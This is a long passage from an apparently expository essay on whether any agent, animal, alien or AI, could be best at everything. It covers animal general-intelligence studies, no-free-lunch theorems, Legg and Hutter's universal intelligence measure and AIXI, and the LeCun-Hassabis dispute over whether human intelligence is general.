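Mice that learn one task quickly also tend to learn others quickly, which would not be expected if animals had only unrelated mechanisms. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five kinds of learning: associating a signal with danger, avoiding a place where something unpleasant had happened, keeping track of their route, telling smells apart and navigating by landmarks. According to *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, the researchers used a genetically varied strain so that the mice would differ as much as possible. Performance correlated positively across all the tasks, and a single factor explained 38% of the differences.

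The 38% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one component would capture at least 20% of the variance even in five unrelated tasks. If the 38% is a first principal component and all the correlations between tasks are equal, each is about 0.23, compared with an average of about 0.30 between human tests. The factor might also partly reflect temperament, because a calm mouse could do better at every task than a frightened one. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined studies of many species in 2020 and found an average correlation of only 0.18, which they considered weak support for general intelligence in animals.

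In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social ones involved learning from others, communicating and understanding what others intended. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% correct, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74% and both kinds of ape about 35%.

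Herrmann's team concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, which later help them learn everything else. Frans de Waal and others objected that the children had an unfair advantage because members of their own species tested them. That could explain some of the gap in the social tasks, though it is hard to know how much.

The same battery has produced conflicting results about whether chimpanzees have a general factor. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues analysed differences between individuals and found no general factor in either children or chimpanzees. The children had separate spatial, physical and social factors, while the chimpanzees had a spatial factor and another that combined physical and social tasks. But in 2014 William Hopkins, Jamie Russell and Jennifer Schaeffer calculated a general score for 99 chimpanzees at an American research centre, and estimated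 that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Herrmann's team compared statistical models to see which fitted the data best. Hopkins's team summarised performance on the tasks with one score. Such a score can be calculated even when the tasks barely correlate, and it can be heritable without being a good summary. The two groups of chimpanzees also had different histories, since Herrmann's lived in African sanctuaries.

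In 2012 Herrmann and Josep Call looked for apes that excelled at everything. They found clusters of abilities rather than a general factor, although one chimpanzee, Natasha, did unusually well across the tasks.

In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik concluded that general intelligence is probably not unique to humans, with the best evidence coming from rodents and primates. David Shuker and colleagues replied that a general factor is a statistical abstraction rather than a trait of an animal's mind, so it reveals little about how minds work or how they evolved. In humans too, correlations between abilities don't show what mechanism produces them, and the animal studies are mostly much smaller. The animal studies make it plausible that some animals have general learning abilities, but don't establish it.

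### Why a general factor does not rank species

Even if every species had a strong general factor of intelligence, we could not use those factors to rank the species. A mouse's score on the mouse factor measures how far it is from the average mouse. If a mouse scores two standard deviations above that average, we still can't tell from that score whether it is more or less intelligent than an average chimpanzee.

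Giving both species the same tests doesn't fully solve the problem, because differences between species may follow a different pattern from differences within a species. The children in Herrmann's study were far better than the chimpanzees at social tasks but no better at physical ones. Averaging the two domains would give the children a lead of about 19 percentage points and hide their tie on physical tasks.

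Researchers can also look for a general factor by comparing species rather than individuals. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland searched about 4,000 papers for reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance in these behaviours and a few measures of diet and group size. So species that do more of one of these behaviours tend to do more of the others. This doesn't show that individuals within a species vary in the same way, or that a scale for primates could include crows or computers.

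### Two animals with remarkable memories

Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in several thousand places and lives on them through the winter. In a 1992 experiment, Russell Balda and Alan Kamil found that nutcrackers could still locate their hiding places better than chance after 285 days.

This ability seems to be specialised. In 1995 Deborah Olson and colleagues gave memory tests to nutcrackers and three species of jay. The nutcrackers were clearly the best at remembering locations, but not at remembering colours. So they don't have a better memory in general, much as the chess master could remember real positions but not shuffled ones.

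Nutcrackers are probably better than an ordinary person at finding thousands of buried seeds. The comparison is indirect, though, because hardly anyone has had to live on seeds they hid months earlier. People with years of practice can also memorise enormous amounts.

Practice proved crucial in the best-known case of an ape outperforming people. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. Five numerals appeared on a screen and were then covered by white squares, which Ayumu had to touch in the order of the numerals they hid. He was right about 80% of the time, even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen. University students did about as well as Ayumu at 650 milliseconds, but were right only about 40% of the time at 210.

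Unlike the students, Ayumu had practised for a long time. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result in 2010. Results from a handful of people can't show which species has the better memory on average, but they do show that humans can reach Ayumu's score. His performance is still impressive for a chimpanzee, and he may well be better at the task than most people will ever be.

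A nutcracker or a chimpanzee would be Pareto optimal if it were the best at even one of these tasks. Neither comes close to dominating people, who are better at many other things.

### What extraterrestrial minds might be like

Nobody has found evidence of life beyond Earth, so claims about extraterrestrial intelligence rest only on argument. Two essays in the 1985 collection *Extraterrestrials: Science and Alien Intelligence* have very different conclusions.

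Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that intelligent aliens would think enough like us for conversation to be possible, because they too would have limited time, energy and materials. An agent that can't do everything has to set priorities, break large problems into smaller ones, and keep track of objects, causes and goals.

Minsky added that there are few simple ideas to find. He described an exploration of the simplest computer programs. Most of them stopped or repeated themselves endlessly, and some of the few that did anything more interesting were in effect counting. He argued that any mind that tries out simple ideas should therefore find the same ones, so he expected aliens to know arithmetic.

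The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought alien science could differ from ours in kind as well as in how advanced it was. What scientists discover depends on their senses, needs and surroundings as well as on nature, because these affect which questions they ask and how they classify things. He imagined jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea, with few solid objects to count or measure. They might compare amounts without using numbers, and their geometry might be about flexible shapes rather than fixed lengths.

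The two arguments are partly compatible. Minsky's is stronger about methods, since the jellyfish would still need to set priorities and divide up their problems, while Rescher's is stronger about subject matter. Minsky and Rescher disagree more directly about arithmetic. Minsky assumes that minds find ideas by trying the simplest first, but evolution may give a species whatever ideas are useful where it lives.

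If Rescher is right, it may be hard even to say what an alien would have to do to be the smartest at everything. It might be far better than people at every problem it had ever thought of, yet have no ability in half the domains on a list made by humans.

*Convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, is the nearest thing to a test of Minsky's view that shared constraints shape minds. If they do so as strongly as he thought, clever animals should resemble each other even when only distantly related.

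Crows and apes have evolved several similar mental abilities, although their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and birds' brains lack the layered cortex that mammals use for much of their thinking. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and how long ago. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens a version of the battery of tests that Herrmann had used with apes and children. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of it, but worse on the spatial tasks.

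Octopuses are a harder test, because their last common ancestor with people was probably a simple worm-like animal that lived roughly 600 million years ago. They can learn mazes and open jars, and some carry coconut shells to shelter in later. But more than half of their neurons are in their arms, which can do much without input from the brain. Most octopuses also live alone and die within a year or two, so unlike apes and many crows, they have little chance to learn from one another.

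The crows and octopuses partly support Minsky, because very different brains have evolved flexible problem-solving. The octopus's arms suggest that the organisation behind this ability can vary a lot. But all these animals live on the same planet, and their nerve cells work in much the same way. Researchers also mostly test them with human-designed puzzles, and are likely to overlook any ability that has no human equivalent.

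## Whether any agent could be best in every possible environment

Aliens might face problems that no human has thought of, so a list of the domains on Earth can't settle whether an agent could be the best at everything. Some mathematicians and computer scientists have instead considered all possible problems. Most of their results suggest that no agent could be the best at all of them, but many of these results depend on problems that nobody is likely to meet.

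### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved the first *no-free-lunch theorems*, which are about learning from examples. In 1997 he and William Macready proved similar theorems about search, such as looking for the lowest point in a landscape. According to these theorems, all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds, found none of them tasty, and now has to predict the other two. There are four possible answers. The table gives the number of correct predictions out of two:

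| Prediction | Neither is tasty | Only the first is | Only the second is | Both are | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Averaged over all possible answers, every prediction is right half the time, the same as a coin toss. A learner who infers from six bad bowls that the next will be bad does no better than one who infers the opposite. The same is true with a million kinds of bowl, because half of the possible answers agree with any guess about an untried kind.

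Wolpert (2020) describes an equally odd result for search in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* Someone looking for low ground does as well on average by walking uphill as downhill, because in most possible landscapes the height of one spot gives no clue to the height of the next. He also points out that *cross-validation*, in which researchers test several methods on data they have set aside and choose the most accurate, works no better over all possible problems than choosing the least accurate.

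If all learners have the same average performance, a learner that does better than another on one problem must do worse on others, so no learner can dominate another. All four predictions in the table are therefore Pareto optimal.

But the averages are equal only because each answer counts equally. A method's average score in a particular world depends on how likely each problem is there. Suppose there is a 70% chance that neither kind is tasty and a 10% chance of each other answer. Predicting "neither" then gets 1.6 right on average, and predicting "both" gets 0.4. Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely, which he doesn't believe, to show that a method's success depends on how well it matches the problems it meets.

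### A sequence that defeats each predictor

Most of the problems in the no-free-lunch theorems have no pattern, so it is not surprising that nobody can learn them. The *diagonal argument* is more troubling because it uses only sequences that a computer program can generate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a version in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for learning from experience. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short proof.

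For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit, a second program can produce an endless sequence in which the first guesses every digit wrong. The second program runs a copy of the first to get each guess, then writes down the opposite.

For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. It will be wrong every time on the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. More time, more memory or random guessing would not help. If the predictor gives probabilities, the second program can write down whichever digit is given the lower probability, so the predictor's guesses are never much better than chance.

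The predictor's designer could patch it to follow the troublesome sequence until a digit fails to match, and then switch permanently to the old method. The new version learns that sequence and everything the old version could learn, with at most one extra mistake. But it is also a program, so there is another sequence it can't learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results of this kind by the philosopher Gordon Belot, in which every computable predictor has a strictly better one. So no computable predictor is best if we judge them by which sequences they eventually learn.

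Legg also showed that a very general predictor has to be a long program. Every predictor fails to learn some sequence that a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate. To learn every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate, a predictor must be roughly a million bits long. A short predictor can still learn some very complicated sequences, though it can't learn all the moderately complicated ones.

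If a computer could simulate a person exactly, the diagonal argument would apply to that person too. Someone with the simulation could always find out which digit the person was about to predict and write down a different one.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

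Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees how they land, and keeps the coins if the guess was right.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Σ means we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

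K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a row of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives about a millionth.

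Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They gave more weight to simple ones because of *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. Another formula fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but people who know this still consider 10 the better answer.

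Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and so weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score 0.03. An agent that earned half the reward in all three would score 0.20. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards. The basic program can learn a little in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

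### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000. It is a mathematical definition rather than a working program. At every step, AIXI considers all the environments that could have produced its observations so far, and weights each environment by how simple it is and how well it predicted them. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average of future reward across these environments, assuming that it will keep choosing well. No agent can score higher because AIXI maximises the same weighted total that the formula measures.

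Nobody could build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that, for the same reason, turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more hopeful about approximations, arguing that, with the right algorithms, more computing power and data would in principle keep raising an agent's score.

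Because AIXI is uncomputable, no program can run a copy of it, so the diagonal argument does not apply to it. AIXI relies on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which eventually learns every sequence that a program can generate. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that this is much less useful than it sounds, because anyone who wants an actual prediction has to stop the calculation. If they use a program to decide when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and the diagonal argument applies to it.

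AIXI has the highest weighted total across environments, but it would not be the best in every one. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note, so an intelligent player soon says yes every time. But the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. That player does better in this environment, although saying yes was the more intelligent choice.

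### Every agent has an environment that suits it

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy (a complete rule for what to do in any situation) is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. They did this by constructing environments that reward one policy and punish its rivals.

If policies A and B are different, B cannot dominate A, because A does better than B in some environment. There must be a situation in which the two first act differently. Perhaps both press a button and see a green light, after which A turns left and B turns right. We can then describe an environment that shows the green light, gives the full reward forever to any agent that turns left, and gives nothing to any other. Leike and Hutter call this a *buddy environment*.

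A buddy environment is always computable, even if the policy it favors is not, because its program needs only the one action to reward and the events before that policy and its rival diverge. Every policy therefore beats any given rival in some computable environment, so no rival dominates it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but by this argument so is a policy of doing nothing forever. The share of agents that no other agent dominates tends to rise with the number of domains, and it reaches 100% when the domains include every computable environment.

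### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

Leike and Hutter's other results concern the weights in the formula. A program's length depends on the computer that runs it or, informally, on the programming language. The formula therefore needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines alters K by at most the length of a translator. This result is called the *invariance theorem*, and it is the main reason for treating Kolmogorov complexity as objective. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

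Changing the reference machine shifts the limit on Solomonoff induction's mistakes in predicting a given sequence by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes.

For example, suppose the reference machine gives a very short program to an environment that behaves normally while an agent follows a certain routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI would then start out almost certain that leaving the routine would be disastrous. As long as it kept to the routine, everything it saw would fit this belief, so it would never learn that the belief was false.

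Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, where a prior is the set of beliefs an agent starts with. If the threatening environment has 100 times the weight of everything else combined, AIXI expects less than 1% of the maximum reward from leaving the routine, so it will stay as long as it expects more than 1% from following it. For example, AIXI would follow a routine that predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. A version of AIXI that maximized only its next reward would still predict well, because threats to its later rewards would not affect its choices.

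With a suitable routine, AIXI's score on the ordinary measure can fall as close to the minimum as one likes. Its score can also fall sharply if AIXI stays the same but the measure uses a different machine. Suppose the new machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever, and any other first action leads to the full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some machine brings the score as close to the maximum as one likes.

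We might avoid the choice of machine by asking instead for an agent that eventually does as well as possible in every environment, however badly it starts. In 2013, Tor Lattimore described such an agent, called BayesExp, which explores more than AIXI. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. But "the best possible" here means the best from the agent's current situation, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap counts as doing perfectly, because nothing it could do there would help. BayesExp also has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are probably disastrous. It is therefore a poor candidate for the smartest agent, at least in any environment where mistakes can be permanent.

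### Whether the real world is like this

The strongest reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real problems don't resemble a random sample of possible ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using the length of the shortest program that can produce a given piece of data. For a long string of 0s and 1s generated by coin tosses, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is less than 1 in 500,000. Real data, such as photographs and their labels, are usually much easier to compress.

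Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner designed for one domain could succeed in others. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then used these images to train neural networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring pixels had no real connection. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave much lower probabilities to number sequences with more complicated formulas. A smaller model gave higher probabilities to simple sequences even before it had been trained on any text.

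Goldblum and colleagues argue that one general learner can handle problems that call for different specialised methods, because it can contain many such methods and test which works best. By their calculation, if a learner used 20,000 test examples to pick from 100 million methods, there would be a more than 99% chance that the error it measured for its choice was within 3.4 percentage points of the true error.

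Goldblum and colleagues make a good case that one learner can be competent in many real domains, but they don't show that it could be the best in all of them. For example, a network designed for photographs may predict flight delays well, but still less accurately than a method designed for tabular data.

Wolpert thinks we need a reason to believe that the world's structure suits a particular method, beyond the fact that it has structure. A landscape could be structured so that walking uphill is the better way to find low ground. He adds that if we average over all the ways problems might be distributed, every method again does equally well.

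Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this repeats the assumption at a higher level, since Wolpert gives no reason to count all those distributions equally. They also cite a 1995 paper by Rao and others, who pointed out that if all answers are equally likely, learning is impossible by definition, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally well.

Wolpert is right that logic alone can't show that one method is better than another. We also have experience, and so far people looking for low ground have done better by walking downhill. As David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century, using past success to predict future success is itself learning from experience, so it can't prove that such learning works. But this problem affects all of science, not only claims about who is smartest.

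Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest a more modest way to justify learning methods. Many standard methods take an assumption as well as data. For example, someone might assume that the price of a flat rises in a straight line with its floor area, then use a general method to find the line that fits best. The theory can guarantee that, with enough data, the method will find nearly the best line, but not that a straight line describes prices well. On this view, a general method works with assumptions specific to each problem, much as a person with a general ability to learn can have knowledge specific to a domain.

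### Whether some reference machines are more natural

Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Nobody designing an ordinary programming language would reserve its shortest programs for environments that punish agents for leaving a routine. But a rule that excludes such machines has been hard to find.

One idea is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from a machine we already trust. But this might not exclude the dogmatic machine in the example above, which needs only about seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. The translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the routine is simple, such as doing nothing. We would still have to choose the trusted machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they can simulate each other, but found that the calculation has no stable answer.

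Recent work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could agree on one machine and write programs in whatever language they like on top of it. That would make results comparable, but the agreed machine could still be arbitrary. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers averaging over many machines, but proves that this gives the same family of predictors as choosing a single one. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a predictor trained with one machine keeps a guarantee of the same form under another. But part of the limit on its errors can grow fourfold for each bit of difference between the machines, or about a trillionfold for 20 bits.

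Other critics doubt that simplicity should have this role at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal on some machine, so advising people to approximate the ideal doesn't rule out any computable method.

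The formula probably still detects large differences between agents. With any sensible choice of machine, an agent that can learn simple patterns should score higher than one that acts at random. But if two capable agents have different strengths, the choice of machine may decide which scores higher.

### Dominance over a limited list

No agent dominates every other across all possible environments, but one might do so across a smaller set of them. In the oatmeal example, suppose the learner finds out that the first untried kind is not tasty. Two of the four possible answers remain: either only the second kind is tasty, or neither is. If neither is tasty, predicting "neither" gets both kinds right, while predicting "only the first" gets one right. If only the second is tasty, predicting "neither" gets one right, while predicting "only the first" gets none. Predicting "neither" therefore dominates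 predicting "only the first", although no such dominance held in either direction when all four answers were possible.

In the same way, a buddy environment keeps a weak agent from being beaten everywhere only if that environment is on the list. A few real tasks are a little like buddy environments. A phone that unlocks only for its owner's face won't open for anyone else, however clever they are. But few people would count such tasks as tests of intelligence, and without them no theorem rules out a single agent being the best at chess, diagnosis, navigation and a thousand other things. Testing is the only way to find out whether any agent is.

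## Whether human intelligence is general at all

People who accept that no agent could be the best in every possible environment still usually assume that humans are generally intelligent. Most definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) depend on this assumption, because they describe an AI system with roughly human breadth and ability.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people only have the illusion of being general. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

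### The case that humans are specialised

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They think evolution prepared people for the narrow set of tasks that kept their ancestors alive, and that this set looks like everything to people because they can't see their own blind spots. They add that where machines have exposed a blind spot, even the best human is weak. They conclude that human intelligence is specialised and only feels general.

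Their main example of a blind spot is chess. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the best player in history, but he would lose to programs that are not especially hard to write. So he is good only compared with other people, who are all bad at chess. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun notes that a $30 gadget can beat you. On the podcast, he blames memory, since people can't keep track of enough branching lines of play.

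They also rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people. If walking feels simple only because evolution prepared us for it, our sense of which tasks are simple is a poor guide to how hard they are.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that two possible arguments for human generality are circular. One is that any educated adult can plan, move around and think abstractly, and the other is that humanity can train somebody for anything from medicine to plumbing. They say both rely on defining "general" by what humans do and then finding that humans are general.

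Moravec's paradox is good evidence that evolution shaped what people find easy. The chess example is weaker because it concerns how well people play, not how many things they can do. Eratosthenes had breadth even though a specialist beat him in each subject. Chess also fits poorly with the claim that people can adapt only to tasks close to those they evolved for. Either chess is close to hunting and gathering, in which case a great many other tasks must be too, or people can learn distant tasks at least moderately well.

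### General or universal

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. He wrote that brains are "extremely general" and are approximately *Turing machines*, idealised computers that can carry out any step-by-step procedure given enough time and memory. He makes the same argument in the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), saying that the brain could in theory learn anything computable. He accepts that every finite system has to specialise to some degree. He found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

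Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, a person has limited time, memory and attention, so "we handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Chess shows how large the gap between theory and practice can be. With pencil and paper, a person could follow the same instructions as a program that examines a million positions a second. But at a minute per position, one second of the program's work would take the person almost two years without sleep.

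The comparison with a Turing machine does little to support Hassabis's argument. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks that made it intelligent. Even if a brain could run any program, the diagonal argument shows that it couldn't learn everything computable, as long as a computer could simulate that brain. Hassabis has stronger evidence in the range of things people have actually learned.

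But counting possible problems doesn't help his critics much either. Suppose objects differ in 60 yes-or-no features, which makes about a billion billion kinds of object. An arbitrary rule for which kinds are edible would need a separate answer for each, far more than a brain could store. Almost all possible rules are like this, so people, and any other agents with a similar memory, can learn hardly any of them. By this standard a person and a pocket calculator are both specialised, so the word no longer distinguishes between them.

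Stuart Armstrong's 2014 essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* made a similar argument about humans, pointing out that people would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated Turing machine will do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict that, and that people have nonetheless specialised in thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialist.

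### What no free lunch can and can't show

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems partly to reject definitions of AGI that cover everything computable, because no finite system could do all of it well. Rejecting those definitions is reasonable, though the diagonal argument would have supported this better.

They also use the theorems to argue that specialists will beat generalists in practice. This does not follow, because real problems are not an even sample of all possible problems. The AI researcher François Chollet made this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), years before the dispute.

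Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument, based on limited resources. An agent that puts all its energy into a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over many. They add that the energy available for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit.

The last step assumes that every task has to be learned separately. A child who learns long addition can add any two numbers, given enough paper, so a limited effort covers infinitely many sums. The rest of the argument also assumes that generalists and specialists have equal resources. If a generalist has ten times a specialist's resources and divides them evenly among ten tasks, it can give each task as much as the specialist gives to one.

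Even so, there is some evidence that tasks compete. Training one neural network on several tasks sometimes makes it worse at each, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore doubt that an AI system that both predicts the shapes of proteins and folds laundry could match AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, at predicting those shapes. But they make an exception for a system that develops specialised parts, as many large models already do by sending each query to a different subset of the network. This exception means that one agent might still be the best at both jobs, as long as it uses different parts for each.

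Armstrong's essay includes a small model of when specialists would win. Give each mind a score for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and let its power be the three scores multiplied together. Suppose three designs take equal effort to build:

| Design | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partly specialised | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
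| Highly specialised | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist wins in this example, even though multiplying the scores favours balanced minds, because a great deal of one ability takes as little effort to build as a moderate amount of all three. If the highly specialised design could reach only 30 for the same effort, its power would be 750 and the even design would beat it. Whether specialists win therefore depends on how much effort abilities take to build, which cannot be derived from any theorem.

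### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to *do* tasks or only be able to *learn* them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so it concerns doing important human tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could test this definition, because the list of jobs keeps growing. They also reject definitions based on the range of tasks humans can do, because they think that range isn't general.

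Their replacement is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

This is presented as an alternative to generality, but it is very broad, since most people would call a machine general if it could learn to outdo everyone at anything. The main change is in focus, from what a system can already do to what it can learn to do. Such a system would not have to be the best at everything at once, because it might lose its skill at surgery while adapting to law. If it were software, though, its owners could keep a separate copy for each skill.

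Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify which tasks count as useful, so the range of tasks in their proposal is hard to test. They find the same fault in OpenAI's definition. Speed alone is also a doubtful measure, because it ignores how much practice and computing power a learner needs. A system might learn a game in an hour by playing ten million rounds on a thousand computers, while a child might take an afternoon but need only five rounds.

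### Chollet's middle position

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start (its *priors*), its experience, and how much new situations differ from those it has already met. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one started with only the rules and played fifty games, while the other started with a library of openings and played ten million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent.

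On this definition, generality is a matter of degree, and humans have a lot of it within a limited range. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can take up many sports, but only those a human body can perform. Mental limits are harder to notice. Chollet notes that people can picture shapes in two or three dimensions but not in four. They are also good at finding a short route that visits every point on a map but bad at finding the longest one, though the two problems are very similar for a computer. These examples are better evidence of specialisation than chess, because a trivial change in the task makes people much worse at it.

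Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they call describing human intelligence as general "in a limited sense" a contradiction. That description seems no more contradictory than calling a shop a general store when it doesn't sell everything.

Other critics think Chollet's definition is incomplete. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue by Yuri Gurevich, one speaker accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. For instance, a retired judge who now learns slowly may still reason superbly about the law.

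Measuring efficiency is also difficult. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the puzzles, found that AI systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so accuracy alone misses most of what Chollet wanted to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that such a test may measure a knack for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

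### Falcons, whales and machines

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky defend human generality by pointing to what people have built. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Either would die in the other's place. Humans evolved to do neither, but they have built machines that carry them faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale. Our ancestors' survival never depended on designing submarines, so people must have a more general ability to solve problems.

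Soares and Yudkowsky accept that this ability isn't universal and admit that nobody has a mature theory of what makes one mind more general than another. But they suggest a difference in how minds learn. If Alice moves to a new town and memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map, Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid traffic, and even help plan the streets of another town. They think general minds learn more like Beth.

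The argument from versatility is strong evidence against the idea that people can only do what they evolved to do. But comparing a jet with a falcon means comparing an entire civilisation with a single bird, because no one person could mine the ore, refine the fuel and design the engine.

### How much of the work culture did

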